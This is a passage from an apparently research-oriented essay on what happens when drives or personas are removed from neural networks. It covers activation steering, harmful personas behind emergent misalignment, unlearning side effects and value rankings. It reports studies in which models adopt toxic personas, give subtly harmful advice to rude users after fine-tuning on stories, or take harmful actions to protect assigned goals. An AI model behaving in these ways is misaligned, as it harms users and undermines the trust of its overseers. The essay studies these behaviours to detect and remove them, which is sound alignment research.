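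The researchers tested capping on prompts that assign the model a harmful persona and then ask it a related question. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers to between 65% and 89% of these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% of the questions alone. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the capping setting based on these same tests, so it might do somewhat worse on new ones.

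A model can also return to the Assistant without any edit. In one conversation, a prompt told Qwen to play an information broker who dealt in insider tips, and it answered several unethical requests. The user then asked ordinary how-to questions, and its activations moved back to the Assistant's usual range. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the runs.

In longer conversations, the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the change in position since the previous answer. Coding and editing requests kept models near the Assistant persona, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away. Which persona is strongest depends on the current situation, as with the maze agents' drives.

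### Removing a harmful persona

With emergent misalignment, researchers can run the reverse experiment by removing a harmful persona that fine-tuning has strengthened. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such personas in versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code or bad advice. They split the model's activations into 2.1 million features using a sparse autoencoder, a common automated method for finding features. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most after fine-tuning.

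The researchers named the feature with the strongest effect on misalignment the "toxic persona". In pre-training documents, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The researchers used the strongest subtraction that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less, so the subtraction could also make the models somewhat less coherent.

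In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported finding directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, which they called persona vectors. Steering along a vector could strengthen or weaken its trait. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, they also found that steering against a trait at one layer during training doesn't always prevent the model from acquiring it, and that bad traits tend to rise and fall together. Subtracting one of these vectors may therefore change several traits.

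Soligo and colleagues computed a direction from the difference between a misaligned model's activations and those of the model it came from. When they deleted this direction at every layer, misaligned answers fell from 17% to 0.25%. Deleting the same direction in models trained on other harmful data removed 90% of the misalignment in one and 78% in another.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also reports new experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To find a harmful persona before any harmful training, the researcher gave the model identical answers under two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the answers were the same, any difference in the activations had to come from how the prompt described the speaker. These differences gave a small set of directions, which the researcher then deleted in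 a misaligned version of the model.

| Experiment | When the deletion applied | Share of misalignment removed |
|---|---|---|
| Soligo and colleagues, every layer | During a run | 99% |
| Soligo and colleagues, one layer | During a run | 76% |
| Drake and Eberstadt, best group of layers | During a run | About half |
| *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* | During a run | 36% |
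| The same paper | Throughout fine-tuning | 100% |

The studies used different models and test questions, so small differences between these shares mean little. But Soligo's team had an advantage because they took the direction from an already misaligned model, and directions from the original model can't include anything the harmful training added.

Deleting the directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero and raised the average coherence score from 85.9 to 96.3 out of 100. Deleting random directions instead left the rate of misaligned answers at 27.5%. But deleting the original directions also kept the model from learning the bad advice in the training data. Because the model never became misaligned, this result gives little evidence about what a model falls back on when an established harmful persona is removed.

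The experiment also didn't measure the model's general ability, or whether it could still portray a reckless character on request. If it couldn't, its good behavior would be a side effect of losing the ability to represent such a character.

### Whether the old Assistant comes back

Wang and colleagues found further evidence that the Assistant survives harmful fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then on only 120 examples of secure code. The second round cut misalignment to 0.1%. A similarly short round of training on correct health advice cut it to 0.5%.

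Further training can teach a replacement, but 120 coding examples can hardly have taught the model how to answer questions about money, power or human relationships. It must have relied on what it had learned earlier. The model trained on health advice also kept writing insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, so the health advice seems to have brought back the Assistant persona without removing that habit.

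How well the returning persona behaves depends on the model's earlier training. Wang and colleagues also studied a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which gave misaligned answers to 7% of their questions before any harmful fine-tuning. Some of these answers suggested suicide to vulnerable users. If someone fine-tuned this model on bad advice and then removed the toxic persona, it would presumably go back to giving such answers.

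*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows how easily the Assistant can acquire a fault that most tests would miss. The study fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about humans helping each other. In 100 of the stories, the helper gave subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The Assistant then gave similarly harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time.

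The Assistant also picked up preferences that the stories only implied. In another dataset, a character's body language suggested a dislike of spreadsheets, although the character gave good advice about them. After training on these stories, a different model, Kimi-K2.6, became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. An assistant that seems to have no preferences may not have faced a choice that would reveal them.

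The Assistant adopted habits more often from helpful characters than from dismissive ones, while a dismissive persona did the reverse. *Story Imprinting* suggests that learning from stories without AI characters may conflict with the persona selection model, but the results fit the finding that the Assistant consists largely of human characters.

### Predicting which persona takes over

A chat model usually behaves like the trained Assistant after a harmful persona is removed, but it plays other characters if the Assistant itself is removed. Both results would follow if personas competed by score, as drives did in the earlier examples.

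Suppose a fine-tuned model picks a persona at random for each answer, with probabilities given by a softmax over the personas' scores. The Assistant scores 6, a malicious character scores 5, and all other characters together score 2. The malicious character then gives 27% of the answers. If a researcher removes it, the Assistant gives 98% of the answers. If the researcher removes the Assistant instead, the malicious character gives 95%.

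This predicts that steering an emergently misaligned model away from the Assistant should make it much more misaligned. Lu and colleagues didn't test such models, but when they used prompts that assign a harmful persona, steering away from the Assistant slightly raised the already high rate of harmful answers.

The lottery comparison is too simple in at least one way, because the scores depend on the question. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the misaligned model gave no misaligned answers to some questions, while nearly half of its answers to others were misaligned.

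A model may also have more than one harmful persona. Wang and colleagues found ten features that strongly controlled misalignment, several of them related to sarcasm. The toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a satire feature could cause factual errors. Removing one of these could leave another controlling the model's behavior.

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that the misalignment directions in its models were specific to each subject area, with no single "evilness" vector. Soligo and colleagues, however, found that directions from different harmful datasets were very similar, with cosine similarities above 0.8 in most layers. Misaligned models may therefore share a single harmful persona or have several, depending on how the misalignment arose.

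### A thin layer over a neutral predictor

One argument for a neutral default is that the Assistant is only a thin layer over a network that predicts text. Models leave the Assistant persona easily, which supports this argument. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to the persona.

Even if the underlying predictor had no preferences about the world, its output wouldn't be neutral. A continuation of "My job is to" has to be in the voice of some kind of speaker, and the pre-training text determines which kinds are likely. A base model therefore defaults to a mixture of characters, weighted by how often they appear in similar text.

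A direct test would compare a chat model that has lost its Assistant persona with the base model it came from. Lu and colleagues already had a way to sort base models' self-descriptions into categories. If the Assistant is a thin layer over the base model, the two models should produce similar proportions of therapists, priests and programmers from the same openings. The differences between Llama, Gemma and Qwen under steering can't answer this question, because the three models differ in both pre-training and post-training.

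*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found that the Assistant persona carries over into a model's other personas more than it would if it were only a thin layer. The study compared features in a small chat model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, when it answered as the Assistant, played one of four roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) or wrote a story. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of answers from the Assistant and from all four roles. Most features for the Assistant's traits and identity were almost absent when the model wrote about characters in a story.

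A persona that replaces the Assistant may therefore keep some of the Assistant's habits, and how someone asks for a character could matter as much as which character they ask for. For example, a role-played dog that comforts the user is still partly the Assistant, whereas a villain in a story may have none of the Assistant's traits.

Danilov and colleagues also suppressed features one at a time. Suppression brought out the Assistant for 11 of 92 features that make text more vivid and literary. The Assistant added comments or gave the characters its own manner. Suppression made the text more literary for 4 of 15 features that bring out the Assistant. The first effect was stronger and more consistent.

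Two of the literary features were active in nearly all stories and most role-play, but in fewer than 8% of the Assistant's ordinary answers. When the researchers suppressed both features during role-play, the model sounded like an assistant trying to portray the character. They found no feature that produced only the Assistant's way of speaking, which seemed to appear whenever the model wasn't immersed in a character. They call the Assistant the default mode of generation.

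The model returns to this default when nothing else is active, but the default isn't neutral, since it includes habits such as offering help and reassurance. The edits were strong, at twice each feature's peak activation, so some of the effects may come from overshooting.

The strength of the default also varies with language, as we would expect of something learned. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) measured how far a model's activations extended along a direction for the Assistant. The average was 47 in languages with plentiful training data and 20 in languages with little. The direction also differed more from the English one in languages with little data. In those languages, a smaller push might make the model switch from the Assistant to another character.

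These results give little support to the masked shoggoth view, which holds that one hidden agent with stable aims is playing the Assistant. Models steered away from the Assistant took on the personas of debuggers, invented humans and mystics, and showed no sign of such an agent. But the tests mostly consisted of asking models who they were. A hidden agent that could play the Assistant could presumably also play a debugger, so its aims would be more likely to show in long tasks where it had something to gain.

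Some evidence suggests that all personas share some machinery. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found a direction that tracks which tasks the Assistant prefers, then used it to steer the model under six different personas. On average, personas chose a given task about 5% of the time when the researchers steered against it and about 95% of the time when they steered toward it. In open-ended conversation, adding the direction appeared to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian.

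The direction therefore seems to represent the preferences of whichever persona the model is playing. It might instead represent how closely the model follows the persona prompt, although the paper presents evidence against this. If the first reading is correct, deleting the direction wouldn't make the model switch to another persona, because it would weaken the preferences of all of them. The model might keep its persona's voice and knowledge but choose between tasks at close to chance. That would be nearer to a neutral default than any behavior that appeared when researchers removed a single persona.

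## Incoherent output and how to tell it from a change of drive

In most of the removals described so far, another drive or persona took over and the network stayed coherent. Gibberish or aimless movement has two possible causes. The network may have no other active drive, so nothing favors one action over another. Or the edit may have pushed its activations to values that never occurred in training, which would make its output poor whichever drive the researcher had targeted.

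Gibberish from a language model usually suggests that the edit damaged the model. A model with no preference among outcomes should still assign much higher probability to some words than to others, because it learned in pre-training which words follow which. A maze agent has only a handful of moves to score, so its aimless movement could come from either damage or the loss of a drive.

### Edits that go too far

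*Why Steering Works* (2026) gives a possible explanation for the damage. In ordinary use, a network's activations seem to stay close to a small region of the space of possible activations. Steering moves them in a straight line, so a large enough step takes them out of that region, and later layers then process them less reliably. The paper assumes this loss of reliability rather than deriving it from the region's shape.

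Suppose training only produces activations at a distance of 5 from zero, such as (3, 4). Adding 5 units of the direction (1, 0) gives (8, 4), at a distance of about 8.9. Deleting the direction gives (0, 4), at a distance of 4. This is closer to 5, but training never produces it either.

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) describes a way to move steered activations back toward their normal range while keeping their meaning. This could help identify the cause of incoherence. If the correction made the output coherent again, the edit was probably too large. But the correction might also restore some of the signal that the researcher removed.

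In a study also titled *What Can We Actually Steer?*, Bas and Novak measured how quality falls as steering gets stronger. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, from writing in capital letters to sycophancy, at strengths from 1 to 20. The target trait peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell steadily and approached zero at the largest strengths. Across all trials, coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100, compared with about 88 when they prompted models to show the behavior. Directions computed from more examples could be applied more strongly before quality collapsed, so a poorly estimated direction may cause incoherence that a better estimate would avoid.

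Those experiments strengthened traits, whereas removing a drive weakens one. *Steering at the Source* (2026) tested both strengthening and weakening on Qwen2.5-7B. Suppressing a trait too strongly also damaged coherence, though coherence collapsed earlier and more steeply when the steering induced an extreme persona. A standard instruction-following test failed to detect the early breakdowns, so researchers who rely on such tests could miss them.

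When a model is steered, a low rate of bad behavior can mean that it still behaves well or that its output has become incoherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B toward misalignment and collected 313 responses at each steering strength. At strength 1, all of them were coherent and only one was misaligned. Only 20% were coherent at strength 3. At strength 5 only 1.3% were, so a low rate of misalignment there would mostly reflect gibberish.

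### What models produce after unlearning

Studies of unlearning show that incoherent output can take the place of deleted knowledge. Gradient ascent can reduce a model's answers to one repeated word, and *ReLearn* (2025) reports an answer that repeats "at" 128 times. The incoherence can also be confined to the deleted topic. After unlearning with *BLADE* (2026), a method that trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about what it should forget, the model sometimes produces strings that aren't language when asked about that topic, but its other answers stay fluent.

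More often, the model gives a related answer instead. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a model which language a certain author writes in. Before unlearning, it answered that she writes in English to reach a global audience. Unlearning cut the probability of that sentence from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model then answered, "She mainly writes in English."

Li and colleagues call this the squeezing effect. Probabilities must add up to one, so lowering the probability of one answer raises others, and most of the gain goes to answers that were already likely. Suppose the original sentence has a probability of 0.6, a paraphrase 0.3 and an unrelated answer 0.1. Deleting the original sentence raises the paraphrase to 0.75 and the unrelated answer to 0.25. The most likely answer is now the paraphrase, which conveys the same information as the deleted sentence.

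A removal can also delete one part of a task and leave the rest. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that had to give the first letter of a verb. After the researchers removed the component for first letters, the model still favored single letters from the word, such as K, E and A for "break", but no longer identified which one to give.

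Some methods train the model to refuse, which makes the result harder to interpret. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) warns that a refusal can conceal intact knowledge, and that a model can also start making up answers. Refusals can also spread to neighboring topics. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trained a model to answer "No idea" about certain events. Of its answers to questions about related events, 4.2% were refusals or broken repetitions, and the rate ranged from 0.5% for space missions to 9.0% for topics close to the Cod Wars.

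### Competence without direction

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates an agent's goal-directedness from its ability by comparing its performance with the best it could do with its abilities. A score of 1 means the agent fully uses its abilities in pursuit of the goal, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A weak agent can therefore score higher than a capable one.

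Suppose a maze agent has lost its drive to reach the cheese and has no other drive. It still walks along corridors without touching the walls and turns back only at dead ends, but it takes each exit from a junction about equally often and reaches the cheese only by chance. An agent that had lost its ability to navigate would walk into walls.

Researchers have to test competence while the edit is active, for example by giving the model another goal. When Mini and colleagues subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector in the same run, the mouse went to the extreme corner, so it could still navigate.

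The test also has to be easy enough for the intact agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used grids that the agent could see in full, because even leading models backtracked needlessly when part of the grid was hidden. That backtracking made it hard to tell poor ability from a missing goal.

A language model can also act competently without reaching any decision. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct goals that it could preserve only by doing harm. They sorted its runs into harmful actions, refusals and runs that reached neither, which gives

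rate of harmful action = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

When the model had to find the relevant facts in a simulated mailbox, it took the harmful action in only 2.8% of runs. But it reached no decision in 84% of runs, and roughly one in six of the decisions it did reach was harmful. Nothing had been removed from this model, but after a removal, the same calculation would show whether a low rate of harm came from better decisions or fewer decisions.

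### Tests that separate the outcomes

A random-direction control rules out the possibility that any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect, but only if the control edit moves the activations as far as the real edit does. Deleting a random direction usually moves them less. In 8,192 dimensions, a typical activation's component along a random direction is only about 1/√8192, or 1.1%, of its length. If its component along the drive's direction is 20% of its length, deleting that direction moves it about 18 times as far.

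Comparing against one random direction isn't enough, either. When Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, steered a model between pairs of conflicting values, random directions shifted its choices by 3.2 points on average, compared with 42.8 for directions built to do this, but some individual random directions had large effects.

Repeating the edit at a range of strengths rules out behavior that appears only because the edit is too strong. A real successor should emerge while the output is still coherent. On the dose scale described earlier, the useful range runs from leaving the signal intact to removing it completely, because stronger edits start to reverse it.

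The researcher can also run the intact network in a situation that lacks the drive's trigger. If the intact network behaves like the edited one, the edit did not create the new behavior. A mismatch suggests that the edit damaged the network or left a signal behind.

A network that never learned the drive shows what the rest of its training produces. Comparing it with the edited network helps to rule out that the apparent successor is a leftover of the removed drive. Several such networks are necessary, because near-identical agents can behave very differently. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) applies this standard to knowledge. After unlearning, a model should be as uncertain about a fact as one that never saw it, as measured by the entropy of its answers:

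H = −Σ P log P, summed over the possible answers

Suppose a question has four plausible answers. A model that never learned the right one might give each a probability of 0.25, for an entropy of 2 bits. If unlearning instead leaves a model giving 0.97 to one wrong answer and 0.01 to each of the others, the entropy is 0.24 bits. That model has acquired a new answer, since merely losing the old one would have left it uncertain. A method that maximizes uncertainty can leave a model more uncertain than if it had never learned the answer.

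If the odds among the remaining options stay the same, the removal did not release one of them more than the others. Damage to the network would probably move the odds toward 1 to 1.

Finally, the researcher can remove the apparent successor as well, to check whether it was in control. If the behavior continues unchanged, something else was governing it. If a third drive takes over, the successor was in control. The mouse experiments don't provide this test, because subtracting the top-right vector had almost no effect.

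### An invented case

In an invented case, an office assistant model with a free hour answers customers, writes tests for its code, tidies files or stops. A researcher finds a direction for the drive to answer customers and subtracts a large multiple of it. The model no longer answers customers, but 70% of its replies are garbled. This result doesn't by itself show that the model had no other drive to take over.

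At a quarter of that strength, which is just enough to bring the signal to zero, only 1% of replies are garbled. With ten random edits of the same size, the model answers customers about as often as before. The table shows its choices over 1,000 runs in each condition, excluding garbled replies.

| Condition | Customers | Tests | Tidying | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 74% | 16% | 6% | 4% |
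| Forecast if only the customer score falls | 12% | 55% | 20% | 12% |
| Customer drive removed | 9% | 41% | 41% | 9% |
| Intact model, no customer messages | – | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Customer and tidying drives removed | 13% | 60% | 13% | 13% |
| Customer, tidying and testing drives removed | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

In the intact model, the odds of tests to tidying were about 2.7 to 1. With 1,000 runs, chance could have put the measured odds anywhere from about 2.0 to 3.6. After the removal, the odds were 1 to 1, which is below that range. Tidying gained more than its proportional share, so this wasn't a plain takeover.

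When no customer messages are waiting, the intact model also tidies as often as it writes tests. The interest in tidying therefore existed before the edit, and the customer drive had been suppressing it. Three models trained without any reward for answering customers divide their time the same way, so tidying isn't a leftover of the customer drive.

When the researcher removes the tidying drive too, the model mostly writes tests. After the researcher also removes the testing drive, the model no longer prefers any of the four options. It picks one at random but still finishes the task. The garbled replies in the first experiment came from the strength of the edit.

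### Forecasting the successor

A researcher might hope to predict the successor to a removed drive by ranking the model's values before the removal. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did the ranking part with 3,000 dilemmas that set values such as truthfulness and care against each other. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind it, and the wins determined Elo ratings for 16 values. Privacy ranked first or second in every flagship model tested. The ratings also had some power to predict behavior on HarmBench, a test of how models handle harmful requests. Across 28 models, a higher privacy rating went with safer behavior, with a rank correlation of 0.51.

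No published study appears to have ranked a model's values this way, removed the top one, and checked whether the second took over. Existing research gives reasons both to expect that a forecast would work and to doubt it.

The ranking depends on how researchers measure it. Chiu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which values mattered more. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked but first in their choices, and the stated rankings were negatively correlated overall with the rankings based on choices. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) found that ten models' priorities shifted between a questionnaire and concrete conflicts.

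*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that models showed different priorities when acting as agents than when answering multiple-choice questions. Their priorities also changed with the software that ran the agent. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve models and found that priorities also differ between model families. A forecast of a model's behavior should therefore be based on observations of that model in the setting where it will work.

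Measured strengths can predict choices in conflicts that a researcher hasn't yet tried. Jaipersaud and Creager had their model compare 14 goals by importance and, separately, 18 harms by severity. They then predicted how far it would favor the harmful option in each conflict:

preference for harm = constant + a × importance of the goal − b × severity of the harm

This explained 56% of the variation in held-out conflicts, which supports the additive model, at least for an intact network. Adding a fictional story moved the preferences toward refusal but largely kept their order, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

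Effort might be another measure of a drive's strength. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models tried to send money through a tool that always failed. They were generally more persistent for recipients they had rated more likable, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.62.

Che and Wu came closer to testing a forecast by intervening. They gave each value a position on a shared axis and used the difference between two positions to build a steering direction for that pair, without data from the pair itself. In Qwen2.5-7B, these directions shifted the model's choices the intended way for all eight pairs tested. But with only a few comparisons, the method put honesty and privacy in the wrong order, and did the same with fairness and privacy, so a ranking built on too few conflicts could give the wrong successor to a removed drive.

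The second-ranked value might also depend on the first. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) compared steering directions with a psychological theory that arranges 20 human values in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones opposite. With the methods that matched the circle best, steering toward one value strengthened compatible values and suppressed opposing ones. If the same links hold when a value is removed, deleting the top value would weaken the second if the two are compatible, and the third might take over.

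On an idealized circle, neighboring values are 18° apart. Deleting one value's direction would leave its neighbor with sin²(18°), or about 10%, of its strength. It would also delete the opposite value, which lies along the same line, and leave only the values at right angles unchanged. Subtracting a large multiple of the direction would instead strengthen the opposite value. Real directions match the circle only loosely (the best rank correlation for Qwen3.5-9B was 0.51 before chat training and 0.33 after), so these side effects should be weaker in practice. They may also vary with context, since *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) found that steering a single internal feature could strengthen a value in some situations and suppress it in others.

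The missing experiment would be fairly simple. A researcher could rank 16 values, delete the direction for the top one and rerun the dilemmas that don't involve it. The remaining 15 values form 105 pairs. If the removal doesn't affect the other drives, the model should choose between the values in each pair at the same rates as before, and the value that ranked second should now win most often. If some rates change, the pairs with the largest changes would indicate which values the deleted one had been weakening or strengthening.
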